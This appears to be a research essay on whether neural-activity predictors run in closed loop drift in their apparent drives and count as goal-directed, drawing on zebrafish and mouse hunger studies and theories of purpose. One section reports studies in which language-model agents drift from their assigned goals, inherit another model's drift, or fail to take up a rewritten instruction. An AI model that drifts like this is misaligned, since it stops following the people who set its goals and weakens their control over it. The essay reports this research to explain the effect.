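The models in these tests are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current language models. The method would suit a neural-activity predictor because the method needs only many sampled continuations of the same history. But the order of events matters in a brain, and a real animal's average activity changes over time, so researchers would have to compare the sampled runs with recorded continuations instead of a constant.

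### When the activity is part of the drive

Neural activity may be part of a drive as well as evidence of it. If certain neurons put an animal into a hunting state, their activity is part of the drive to hunt. A defender of the predictor could then object that a random burst in those neurons changes the drive, as it might in a living brain, rather than causing the model to misread it.

Ortega and colleagues' own analysis supports this objection. In a version of the game they consider, the choice comes first and determines where the prize is, so a model that treats its own choice as evidence about the prize gets the right answer. Whether self-generated activity misleads a model therefore depends on whether that activity causes the drive or only results from it.

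How an apparent drive shifts in a neural-activity predictor depends largely on which neurons the researchers recorded. If they recorded the neurons that set the drive, the model's history already contains the neural part of the drive, and a good model has little reason to infer it from movement. For example, if an animal lunges by chance while its hunting neurons are quiet, the lunge adds little evidence about whether it is in a hunting state. But a random draw in the hunting neurons does change the state of the simulated brain.

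If the researchers recorded only neurons closer to the muscles, the model has to infer hunger from movement-related activity. A chance burst in those cells wrongly raises its estimate of hunger, as in the box game, and the higher estimate makes further approach activity more likely. In the animal, those cells responded to hunger but didn't cause it, so a chance burst would not have made the animal hungrier.

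The mouse-spike predictor is probably in the second situation for hunger. Minnick and colleagues sort the recorded neurons into eight groups of brain regions, and none of them is the hypothalamus, which is central to hunger. A whole-brain zebrafish model has better coverage, but its recordings of any one cell are slow and noisy, so the model may still use movement-related activity to fill in what they miss.

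The objection also applies only to the brain's part in a drive. Hunger includes hormones, the gut and the body's energy stores, and sampling neural activity does not change these. Even when a random draw does change the drive, the new state has to last about as long as it would in the animal, which is difficult for a model to learn.

### Slow states and short memory

In larval zebrafish, such states can last for minutes. João Marques, Jennifer Li, Drew Robson and colleagues used a moving microscope to follow freely swimming fish for 50 to 80 minutes as they hunted single-celled prey. Max Planck Society's *A critical switch that controls brain state* (2019) reports that they found two states: exploitation, in which a fish slows down and hunts with great focus, and exploration, in which it speeds up, roams and pays little attention to prey. The researchers explain in Harvard Gazette's *Helping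 to uncover the mechanism controlling brain states* (2019) that the hunting state lasts about 5 to 8 minutes, and that an exploring fish routinely ignores prey even if it is hungry.

The states follow the activity of a cluster of serotonin-releasing neurons in the dorsal raphe, near the base of the brain. Their activity jumps and then declines slowly, which Robson compares to a battery discharging. *From perception to behavior*, a review of hunting circuits, reports that the full cycle takes roughly 20 minutes and runs without any obvious external trigger. However, a change in brightness can interrupt the cycle, and catching prey can prolong the hunting state. According to *Topographically organized dorsal raphe activity modulates forebrain sensory-motor representations*, another brain-wide imaging study links the dorsal raphe to the switch from active effort to passivity.

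The zebrafish model of Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues has about four seconds of history. That may be enough if it can read the activity of the raphe neurons, because their current level indicates how much of the hunting state is left. But the level the model predicts has to decline at the right speed. Suppose the level falls by 0.5 percent a second in the fish and by 1 percent a second in the model. A one-second forecast would be almost identical at either rate, but the model's fish would stop hunting in about half the time.

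Without access to that signal, a short-memory model can't distinguish a state that has just begun from one about to end, so at best it can assign the same chance of switching to every second. Even if spells averaged the right length, say six and a half minutes, only about 17 percent would last between 5 and 8 minutes, and more than half would be shorter than 5 minutes.

Getting the average right is hard too, because training barely penalises errors in the chance of a rare event. Take a state that an animal leaves with probability q = 0.005 each second, and a model that gives p = 0.01. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the expected cost of the error per second is

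q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.0015 nats

This penalty is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The error adds very little to the penalty, but it cuts the average spell from 200 seconds to 100. By comparison, overestimating the rate of one neuron that fires 0.3 spikes per 50-millisecond bin by a tenth adds about 0.028 nats a second, or 18 times as much. With a thousand neurons to fit, training can therefore reduce the penalty much more through small corrections to their rates than by correcting the timing of the drive.

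If the error affects only one of the two states, it also changes how the animal seems to divide its time.

| | Chance of leaving hunting, per second | Chance of leaving exploring, per second | Average hunting spell | Average exploring spell | Share of time spent hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.005 | 0.005 | 200 s | 200 s | one half |
| Model with both chances too high | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 s | 100 s | one half |
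| Model with one chance too high | 0.01 | 0.005 | 100 s | 200 s | one third |

The last model behaves differently from the animal because of an error of half a percentage point in one probability, but an observer would probably conclude that the model cares less about food than the animal did.

The recordings may be too short to reveal such an error. With a 20-minute cycle, an hour of recording contains about three switches in each direction. If the switches came at random, a rate estimated from three of them would have a standard error of nearly 60 percent. Pooling recordings from many fish would help if their cycles are similar.

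Short memory also makes a model more sensitive to its own random output. Suppose the model in the hunger example has a history of only five steps. An animal that is hungry throughout will fail to approach food on three or more steps in about 6 percent of five-step stretches. After such a stretch, the model puts the probability of hunger at 0.14 or lower. When the model is forecasting a recording, the animal soon approaches food again, which corrects the estimate. In a free run, the model's next outputs follow from the mistaken estimate and tend to confirm it. The model therefore keeps switching between the two drives at random intervals, whereas with unlimited memory it would settle permanently on one.

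### Copying the last action

A model's apparent drive can also persist for too long. Imitation learning researchers call this the copycat problem. A driver is usually doing the same thing, such as braking or cruising, as a tenth of a second earlier. If drivers change what they are doing in only 2 percent of such intervals, a program that always repeats the previous action is right 98 percent of the time, but it would never get a stationary car moving.

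Such a program has learned a real regularity but has the cause wrong. The driver kept braking because the obstacle was still there, whereas the program, when it acts, keeps braking only because it has just braked. The imitator that played machine 3 for 19 rounds behaved much like this, although it received the result of every round. It had an exact model of the expert, so its repetition came entirely from treating its own choices as evidence. In a trained network, it can be hard to tell whether repetition comes from this or from having learned the wrong cause.

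The benefit of this shortcut depends on the kind of recording. For the mouse spikes, Minnick and colleagues predicted that each neuron would repeat its count from the previous 50-millisecond bin, and the correlation with the true counts was about zero (−0.003). A spike predictor therefore gains almost nothing by copying single neurons. With calcium signals, repeating the last value works well over short spans, so a calcium-trained model is more likely to learn the shortcut. Run on its own output, such a model might keep a fish hunting, fleeing or resting long after the stimulus that started the behaviour had gone, which would look like a very persistent drive.

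### What language-model agents show

Language-model agents also take their own output as input for long periods. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, over contexts that reached more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). All the agents tended to drift further from the original goal when the task was long and the competing pressure was strong. This seemed to be partly because they became more likely to continue whatever pattern the context contained.

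Newer models keep to their goals better, but they can still drift when given a history of another model's drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to cut emissions. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably. The researchers then had newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Several of them, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, moved further from the stated goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

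In a second experiment, Menon and colleagues tested how a model's earlier actions affect its later ones. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually adopted it, as did the GPT and Gemini models. In the two models that failed, the record of earlier actions seems to have influenced behavior more than the current instruction did.

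A model's manner can drift as well as its goals. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models moved far from their usual assistant character when discussing emotional problems or the nature of AI, but only slightly when coding or writing. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some models in a coding session of 9,643 steps. Compressing the earlier history did not reliably reverse the drift, but a single message reasserting the assistant's role largely did.

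In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They mapped the replies by meaning and style and found that the debates began similarly, but each model's replies ended up in a separate region. When they repeated some debates with different random draws, the replies returned to comparable regions. This looks more like one-way drift than the random settling of a calibrated predictor.

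The comparison with neural-activity predictors holds only in part. In both cases output returns as input, and the borrowed histories in Menon and colleagues' experiment show that past actions can change what a model pursues while its stated goal stays the same. But a language-model agent has an explicit instruction, and some of its drift may come from losing track of that instruction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites the hypothesis that the instruction has less influence as the conversation grows. A neural-activity predictor has no such instruction, and no message could remind it of its role. None of these experiments involves a bodily drive, either. They make drift in a predictor more plausible, but they don't show how large it would be or in which direction it would go.

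### How to measure drift

Researchers would first need a rule that decides, from neural activity or movement, which state an animal or a model is in at each moment. They would set the rule using recordings and then apply it unchanged to the model's runs. Occupancy, the share of time spent in each state, is the simplest measure to compare, but it can match even if the model enters and leaves each state twice as fast as the animal. Dwell times, the lengths of unbroken spells in one state, would show the difference. Their whole distribution matters, because a model with a constant chance of switching can have the right average but far too many short spells. Leaving out spells cut off by the end of a recording would make the animal's states look shorter than they are, because long spells are the most likely to be cut off.

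The surroundings have to match too. In the dark, zebrafish larvae alternate between wandering for about 8 seconds and cruising for about 4, according to *Uncovering multiscale structure in the variability of larval zebrafish navigation*, whereas in the light they prefer fast cruising. A model tested in a bright simulated tank could seem to have drifted when it was only responding correctly to the light.

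Repeated runs from one start can distinguish random settling from one-way drift. The researchers would give the model the same recorded history several hundred times, change only the random draws, and plot the share of runs in each state over time. If the hidden state is fixed, as in the hunger example, the average estimate should stay constant while the runs spread apart. If the state switches, the share in each state should change as fast as it does in real animals. Using the switching chances in the table above, 68 percent of animals that start hunting would be hunting 100 seconds later, compared with 57 percent of runs of the model that switches too fast. With 400 runs, the random error in the model's share is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect this difference. The animals' share will be less certain, because each hour of recording supplies only about three such starts.

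None of these measures shows whether the model is using its own actions as evidence. To test this, researchers could replace one sampled approach in a single run with a non-approach, changing only the movement-related neurons and leaving the body, the senses and any recorded drive neurons unchanged. If the model's later activity shifts towards that of a sated animal, and the shift outlasts the movement, the model has inferred a drive from its own output. Holding the sensory input fixed during the test would confine the effect to the inner loop. Repeating the test with the body connected would show whether sensory feedback corrects or reinforces the false estimate.

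## What happens to hunger when nothing in the loop can satisfy it?

Hunger is a hidden state that a model has to infer, but it also grows as the body uses energy and shrinks as the gut absorbs food. Like thirst and the need for warmth, it is a feedback loop through the body, in which a shortage leads to an action that reduces the shortage. The energy store is part of the body's state s, and signals from the gut and blood are part of the sensory input u. Simulated bodies built to study movement have joints and eyes but usually no stomach. A predictor attached to such a body could produce every movement of a meal without changing the energy store, if there is one.

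### Drive as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body by a list of quantities such as glucose, water and temperature, each with a set point, its ideal level. If h is the current level of a quantity and h* its set point, the drive is

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where the sum runs over all the quantities. The reward from an outcome that changes the body by K is the drop in drive:

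r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here H stands for the whole list of levels. Keramati and Gutkin need n > m > 1 to match how animals behave. With n = 4, m = 2 and only energy in the list, the drive is the square of the energy deficit. An animal 4 units short has a drive of 16. A snack worth 1 unit lowers this to 9, so its reward is 7. The same snack has a reward of 1 for an animal 1 unit short. For an animal at its set point, the reward is −1 because the snack pushes the body past the ideal level.

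Digestion takes much longer than eating, so an animal that learned only from the final change in its body would learn slowly. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain estimates K from taste and smell and calculates the reward from that estimate, while the body changes by the true K. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories, so the estimate is higher than the true K. If it tastes like 1 unit of food, an animal 4 units short gets a reward of 7 from a sip, remains 4 units short, and gets another 7 from the next sip.

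They support this with an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to press a green key for water. The experimenters disabled the green key and introduced a yellow one. For some animals, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they pressed it more and more until they had drunk enough. For others, it delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, and they never developed the habit of pressing it. Animals that received water by both routes stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. The taste of the water therefore made the animals keep pressing the key, but their thirst ended once enough water had entered the body by either route.

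The theory is a computer model that reproduces earlier experiments, so it doesn't show that a brain calculates these quantities. But recordings from neurons that promote hunger show a similar division between a fast estimate and a slow correction.

### Neurons that go quiet before the first bite

Activating AgRP neurons, which lie in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, makes well-fed mice eat voraciously. Siemian, Arenivar and colleagues (2021) trained mice to report whether they felt hungry or full, and found that activating these neurons made full mice respond as if they had fasted.

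Researchers long expected AgRP neurons to quieten gradually during a meal, as nutrients and hormones built up in the blood. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, tested this by recording the neurons' combined calcium signal through an optical fibre. When they gave a pellet of chow to mice that had fasted overnight, the signal fell by 37 percent within five minutes. On average, 96 percent of that fall came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect, as did chow given to mice that were already full.

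The fall depended on whether the mouse could expect to eat:

- Peanut butter in a cage, which mice could see and smell but not reach, lowered the signal by 39 percent after two minutes.
- The smell of hidden peanut butter lowered it by only 12 percent, and the effect disappeared within eight minutes.
- When Chen and colleagues took chow away after two minutes, the signal climbed back, but much more slowly than it had fallen. The time constant, roughly the time needed for two thirds of a change, was 15 seconds for the fall and 258 seconds for the recovery.

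Su, Alhadeff and Betley (2017) found in *Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity* that a lasting fall in AgRP neuron activity requires nutrients and is proportional to the calories the mouse obtains. Hormones that the gut releases during digestion had the same effect. Mice could learn in a single trial that a food was nutritious, after which the food produced the early fall. According to Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System*, this learned fall lasted only about 200 seconds when the mice ate a calorie-free gel.

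The firing of AgRP neurons also changes over hours. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (2015) reports that in mice with free access to food, AgRP neurons fired five times as much in the afternoon as in the morning, as the animals' energy deficit grew.

Hunger neurons cause eating even though they go quiet just before it starts. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* proposes that their earlier activity has a lasting effect that keeps the animal eating. But the review *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* describes their activity as unpleasant for the animal and suggests that it could serve as a teaching signal. An animal might then eat partly to keep the feeling from coming back.

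A predictor trained on these recordings could forecast the activity without settling that dispute. It could learn that the signal falls when food appears, falls further for peanut butter, and rises again if the food is taken away. The slow recovery would be harder to learn because only about 0.2 percent of the recovery happens in half a second.

If every recorded meal contained calories, the predictor could not learn whether eating movements or nutrients keep the activity low, because the two would always occur together. A model with no input from the gut would have to predict the lasting fall from the movements. Its forecasts of activity during ordinary meals would be correct even though it had learned the wrong cause. Recordings of mice eating the calorie-free gel, or receiving nutrients directly into the stomach, would separate the two causes.

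### Three kinds of rollout

This example is a prediction, not an experimental result. A simulated animal uses 1 unit of energy an hour and eats meals of 4 units. An engineer could run its brain model with no drive variable, with satiety that the model replays after eating movements, or with a simulated physiology that provides input to the model.

| Test | No drive variable | Replayed satiety | Simulated physiology |
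|---|---|---|---|
| The food has no calories | Eats at its usual rate | Stops after a meal of the usual size and stays full for the usual time | Stops for a few minutes, then looks for food again |
| Food is in sight but out of reach | Keeps approaching at its usual rate | Stays hungry, unless the neural pattern of eating occurs anyway | Gets hungrier as the store empties |
| The run outlasts the recordings | Behaves the same indefinitely while its energy store drifts | Repeats the cycles it learned | Eats according to its store, until the deficit goes beyond anything in the recordings |

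Eon Systems' embodied fly is close to a system with no drive variable, because it largely lacks internal states. Eon notes that hunger, satiety, arousal, mating state and egg-laying all change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus. The company says its model also largely lacks learning and plasticity (changes in the connections between neurons). As Eon describes the system, nothing would make the fly refuse more banana because it was full.

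A model of this kind can make a simulated animal eat the right amount on average and still fail to keep it alive. Suppose the animal starts meals at random, once every four hours on average, and its expected intake exactly matches its needs. After 100 hours, its total intake in a single run typically differs from its needs by about 20 units, or five meals, because going longer without food doesn't make it more likely to eat. An animal that eats whenever its deficit reaches 4 units never falls further behind than that if food is available.

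In **replayed satiety**, the model has learned that a certain pattern of activity follows a meal, and it produces that pattern whenever a meal seems to have happened. If the food had no calories, the simulated animal would eat six meals a day, appear satisfied after each one, and end the day 24 units short.

Preventing the simulated jaw from closing on the food might not expose the problem. If the model still generates the neural activity of chewing, its own output could trigger the satiety sequence. This would be another case of a model inferring a drive from its own activity.

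Living animals replay learned bodily responses too. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. The temperature drop gradually disappeared because the animals learned to warm up at the signal. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The response weakened over the next few sessions without alcohol. A predictor with fixed parameters could not unlearn its response this way, though one with a long enough history might have learned from the recordings how such responses fade.

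**Simulated physiology.** The engineer adds an energy store to the body, drains it as the body moves, refills it with the calories from food, and passes its level to the model as a sensory input. The model can use that input properly only if its training recordings came with measurements of the animals' energy state, such as blood glucose or hormone levels. Otherwise the engineer has to choose by hand which neurons the signal excites and how strongly, as Eon did for its fly's senses.

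In Chen and colleagues' recordings, an injection of ghrelin, a hunger hormone from the stomach, raised the AgRP signal by 71 percent within five minutes. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports that blocking the receptor for GIP, a hormone the gut releases after meals, weakened the effect of infused nutrients on AgRP neurons.

Such a physiology would need to include more than energy. In *Cold-induced hyperphagia requires AgRP neuron activation in mice*, cooling the floor under a mouse from 30°C to 14°C quickly raised AgRP activity. AgRP neurons also don't account for all eating. According to *Palatability Can Drive Feeding Independent of AgRP Neurons*, mice can eat without them when the food is tasty enough.

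The most misleading arrangement may be a predictor trained with signals from the gut and then attached to a body that has no gut. The engineer has to supply a value for the missing input. If that value represents an empty stomach, each meal would quieten the hunger neurons for a few minutes, and then the model would look for food again, however much the body had eaten. If it represents a full stomach, the model might hardly look for food at all. Depending on the value chosen, an observer could conclude that the same trained network had an insatiable appetite or none.

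Eating the calorie-free food doesn't by itself show that a model lacks real regulation. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* found that activating AgRP neurons made full mice drink more saccharin, so a well-regulated hungry animal may also consume calorie-free food. Whether hunger returns afterwards, and how soon, distinguishes the rollouts.

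Long runs would be a problem even with a good simulated physiology. After a day without calories, the simulated animal may be further from its set point than any recorded animal was, so the model has to extrapolate to how a starving brain behaves. The body's responses also change over time. The review *From identity to function* describes continuous recordings in which AgRP activity followed a daily rhythm that did not depend on meals. In *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, six weeks on a high-fat diet weakened the neurons' response to the sight and smell of food. An engineer could add a clock to the simulated physiology fairly easily, but a model trained on recordings that each lasted a few hours would have no examples of how the brain's sensitivity to food changes over weeks.

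Some simulated agents already have a physiology. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) studies long-term feeding in such agents, using a reward based on the state of the body, much as Keramati and Gutkin propose. But these agents learn from the reward, not from neural recordings.

### What the mouse recordings leave out

The mouse-spike predictor would probably be limited to the first two kinds of rollout because it has a short history and no group of neurons from the hypothalamus. Minnick and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.175 for 1,780 neurons in motor cortex and 0.080 for 459 neurons in a group they call "limbic/other". Limbic regions are involved in emotion and motivation, but this difference may not mean that the model is good at movement and poor at drives.

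The scores don't support such a strong conclusion. The limbic group is a mixed category with about 2 percent of the sorted neurons. How often and how regularly a neuron fires also affects how well any model can predict it. Minnick and colleagues found that these two statistics explained 25.7 percent of the variation in scores between neurons, and that adding the brain region raised this only to 27.5 percent. The ranking of regions was the same for all seven networks, so it probably isn't an accident of one design, although the networks shared their training data and procedure. For the hippocampus, which also scored fairly low, Minnick and colleagues suggest that activity depends on processes slower than the half-second the model receives. The same may be true of drives, but the researchers did not test a longer history.

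The mice's thirst may still have affected these results. Mice in tasks of this kind usually work for drops of water, so they probably become less thirsty during a session. The networks were trained on the first 70 percent of each session, and the regional scores come from the 15 percent that followed. So the training data may have come mostly from thirsty mice, and the test data from the same mice when they were less thirsty.

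Firing changed over the session. A simple model that predicted each neuron from its own past reached a correlation of about 0.17 on training data from one session, but scored about 0.001 on the later data from all sessions. Minnick and colleagues attribute the failure to shifting firing statistics but don't say what caused the shift. Tiredness or slight electrode movement could have contributed as much as thirst.

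### Reading a drive from the rest of the brain

The predictor may not need recordings from the hypothalamus, because drives leave traces elsewhere. A thirsty mouse moves differently from a sated one, and its cortex responds differently to the same cue. If those traces are strong enough, a model could recover part of the drive from them.

Good evidence for such traces comes from William Allen, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues (2019), who recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions while thirsty mice drank until they were sated. A brain-wide pattern of activity distinguished thirst from satiety. When the researchers activated thirst-sensing neurons in the hypothalamus of sated mice, activity across the brain returned to the thirsty pattern, which time or tiredness could not easily explain.

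Other states also affect neural activity. Nicholas Steinmetz and colleagues, who made 39 of the recordings that Minnick and colleagues use, reported in 2019 that activity before a stimulus differed according to whether the mouse was engaged in the task. Thirst probably affects engagement, though the two are not the same. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that bodily needs affect a wide range of brain circuits. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* describes neurons in the medial septum, outside the hypothalamus, that respond to food odours and reduce eating.

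This makes it plausible that a predictor could start a rollout in roughly the right state. If its starting history came from a thirsty mouse, its first forecasts would also be for a thirsty mouse. But the model can't learn from the traces how the state should change when the simulated body drinks. In a real mouse, that change depends on water reaching the body, and cortical activity reflects it only afterwards.

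A decoded state may also differ from the drive that controls behaviour. Yoav Livneh, Mark Andermann and colleagues showed this in 2020 by recording from the insular cortex of mice, which receives signals from the internal organs. Its ongoing activity followed the gradual return from hunger or thirst to satiety. When the researchers activated hunger or thirst neurons in the hypothalamus of sated mice, the mice sought food or water again, but the ongoing activity in the insula still matched a sated body. A decoder trained on that activity would have classified the mice as full while they were looking for food.

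Allen and colleagues saw brain-wide activity follow the artificial thirst, while Livneh and colleagues saw ongoing insular activity follow the actual state of the body. These results don't necessarily conflict, because different brain regions and measures of activity can carry different information. But someone who decodes "hunger" from a predictor's output needs to know whether the decoder picks up the artificial drive or the body's actual state. Even a correct decoder would show only that the information is present. Showing that this information affects what the model does next requires changing it, as researchers did in living animals by activating the neurons.

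Researchers could combine decoding with the calorie test. They would give the simulated animal two foods with the same taste, smell and texture, only one of which refills its energy store, and decode hunger from the model's activity for an hour after each meal. The decoded hunger would follow the same course after both foods if the model replays satiety. If the model responds to its simulated physiology instead, the two courses should separate within minutes, at about the time when a real mouse's hunger neurons become active again.

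## Is the model goal-directed before the loop is closed?

A predictor that responded to a simulated energy store would make its body look for food whenever the store ran low, and most observers would say the body was seeking food. Before it had a body, the same network only produced forecasts. The main definitions of having a goal disagree about whether the body gave the network a goal or revealed one it already had. Goal-directedness here means the tendency to reach the same outcome by different actions when circumstances are disturbed. Two very small models show why the definition mentions disturbance.

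### Two models that fit the same recording

Suppose an animal starts 10 units from a target and covers a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. It moves 2 units, then 1.6, then 1.28, and so on. If e(t) is the remaining distance and m(t) the movement, two rules reproduce this approach exactly:

Correcting model: m(t) = 0.2 e(t)

Replaying model: m(t) = 2 × 0.8ᵗ

The correcting model uses the distance that remains. The replaying model ignores the distance and plays back a time course. Now let a current push the body 0.1 units away from the target at every step. With the correcting model, the distance follows

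e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + 0.1

and settles at 0.5, where a correction of 0.2 × 0.5 exactly offsets the push. The replaying model still moves the body a total of 10 units, while the current carries it back by 0.1 a step.

| Steps | Distance without the current, both models | Replaying model in the current | Correcting model in the current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.61 |
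| 50 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |

A predictor can replay a sequence of movements without a clock. Its neural history contains its last command, so it can produce the same sequence with the rule m(t+1) = 0.8 m(t). Any predictor trained on past activity could learn such a rule. In a long run, the mouse-spike model of Minnick and colleagues could do little else, because it has no sensory input through which a body could signal a change in distance.

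Undisturbed recordings of any length can't be used to distinguish the two models, because the elapsed time, the last movement and the remaining distance all determine one another. Recordings from several starting distances would rule out a fixed time course, but not a model that uses the distance only at the start, to scale its time course. Detecting that model requires a change in the distance partway through the approach. Ordinary recordings contain some accidental disturbances, because animals slip and misjudge, but these may be too small or rare to affect training much.

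### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave the classic argument that purpose depends on feedback. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of a wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that extrapolated an aircraft's track to forecast its position when a shell arrived. So this theory of purpose also began with a predictor meant to control something.

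Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at attaining a goal. They add that all such behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which signals from the goal reduce the remaining error. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in this sense. The replaying model is like a clock, which is not purposeful even though it was designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

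Rosenblueth and colleagues also discuss a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement once it has begun. They class the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, which fits awkwardly with their claim that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback. They address this by requiring signals from the goal only "at some time". The snake looked before it struck, much like the model that reads the distance once and then plays a scaled time course. They consider continuous feedback more effective, particularly when the goal moves.

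On this view, a predictor running on recordings has no purpose, because its output doesn't change the signals it receives. A body is necessary for purpose but not sufficient. Even with a body, the replaying model would receive signals about the target, but its output would not depend on them. And if the readout had the wrong sign, feedback would increase the error instead of reducing it.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, put the idea into two equations:

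output = f(input)

input = g(output) + h(disturbance)

The function f describes the organism, g is the path through the environment from its output back to its input, and h is the effect of everything else. Powers argues that organisms behave in order to control what they sense, and that their output varies to cancel most of the effect of a disturbance. When a predictor runs on recordings, g is zero, so the predictor still turns inputs into outputs but doesn't control anything.

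But his account allows part of a purpose to exist before the loop is closed. Powers identifies purpose with a reference signal, the value at which a system holds its input. Processes inside the organism set this value, and outsiders can only infer it from the states that the organism keeps restoring. In his mathematics, the evidence for it comes from a constant term in f. The correcting model has such a constant. If its rule had been m = 0.2(e − 3), it would have stopped 3 units short of the target and held that distance against pushes in either direction. The 3 would be in the model before it had a body. A predictor could therefore contain a reference value without yet controlling anything.

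Park and colleagues apply this tradition to models of the brain. They say such a system differs from any other pair of coupled systems because the agent maintains a hidden control objective and regulates its sensory input and internal state to suit that objective. In their view, a black-box model that only reproduces sequences of behaviour does not meet this criterion.

### The same weights before and after

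An opposing view is that the correcting model is already goal-directed, because connecting a body changes none of its weights, the numbers that training sets. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle compared many mental terms to words such as "brittle". A pane of glass is brittle even if nobody ever hits it, because it would shatter if somebody did. In the same way, the correcting model would reach the target if it had a body, so closing the loop would only give it the opportunity. The short calculation behind the table above is enough to show this without building the body.

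This argument describes the model's responses correctly, but it wrongly treats approaching the target as a property of the weights alone. The calculation used both the model's rule and a rule for the body, in which each movement reduces the distance to the target. If the steering were reversed, the distance would follow e(t+1) = 1.2 e(t), and the same weights would drive the body to about six times its starting distance from the target in ten steps.

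An engineer who attaches the predictor to a different body, or sets the gains differently, may get a system that pursues something else. Someone who thinks the predictor is already goal-directed can reasonably reply that the recordings came from a particular body, in which certain neurons turned the animal left, and that this body fixes the correct connection. But this reply treats the predictor as goal-directed only when it is paired with a specified body.

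### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter definition, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

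This definition excludes some standard examples of feedback. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent by itself. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

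The correcting model is not an agent by this standard, whether or not it has a body. When the steering is reversed, it keeps applying the same rule even as the target gets further away.

If we include the process that created a brain predictor, the chain from the animal to the finished model does adapt, but only because the animal does. If the animal's steering had been reversed during the recordings, the animal would probably have learned to steer the new way, and both the recordings and the predictor trained on them would have been different. Training on a fixed set of recordings can't adjust the model to the effects of its own output, because that output had no effects. If an engineer later built a body with reversed steering and retrained the predictor on the same recordings, they would get the same model.

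A predictor with frozen weights might still adapt within a run, because its output depends on its input history, which changes as the run proceeds. If some of the recorded animals experienced reversed steering and learned to compensate over several minutes, a predictor with several minutes of history could learn to forecast that change. When controlling a body with reversed steering, it might steer the wrong way at first, then reverse its commands once its history included turns with the wrong effects.

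Kenton and colleagues allow for this case. They describe a mouse that experimenters place in the same small maze repeatedly, so that it can adapt between attempts, and they would measure its policy once the learning has settled. A long run of a predictor could count as many such attempts. But the mouse-spike model's half-second history and the zebrafish model's four seconds are probably too short for the predictor to adapt this way, unless the neural activity itself carries a lasting trace of what the animal has learned.

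Training can adapt a predictor to the effects of its actions, or the predictor can adapt within a run while its weights stay fixed. It may also not adapt at all. Training on recordings alone doesn't provide the first kind of adaptation. A predictor given long histories and trained on suitable recordings could learn the second, but no existing brain predictor appears to have shown it.

### Goals as useful descriptions

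The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much it helps. They choose a utility function, which scores outcomes, and work out the most random behaviour that would achieve each average score. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts what the system does, and calculate how much better it predicts than random guessing.

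In the simplest example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right with equal probability. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best goal-based prediction gives its choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would get the same score, because the measure treats reliable avoidance as equally goal-directed. A body with its steering reversed could therefore score highly with respect to food that it never reached.

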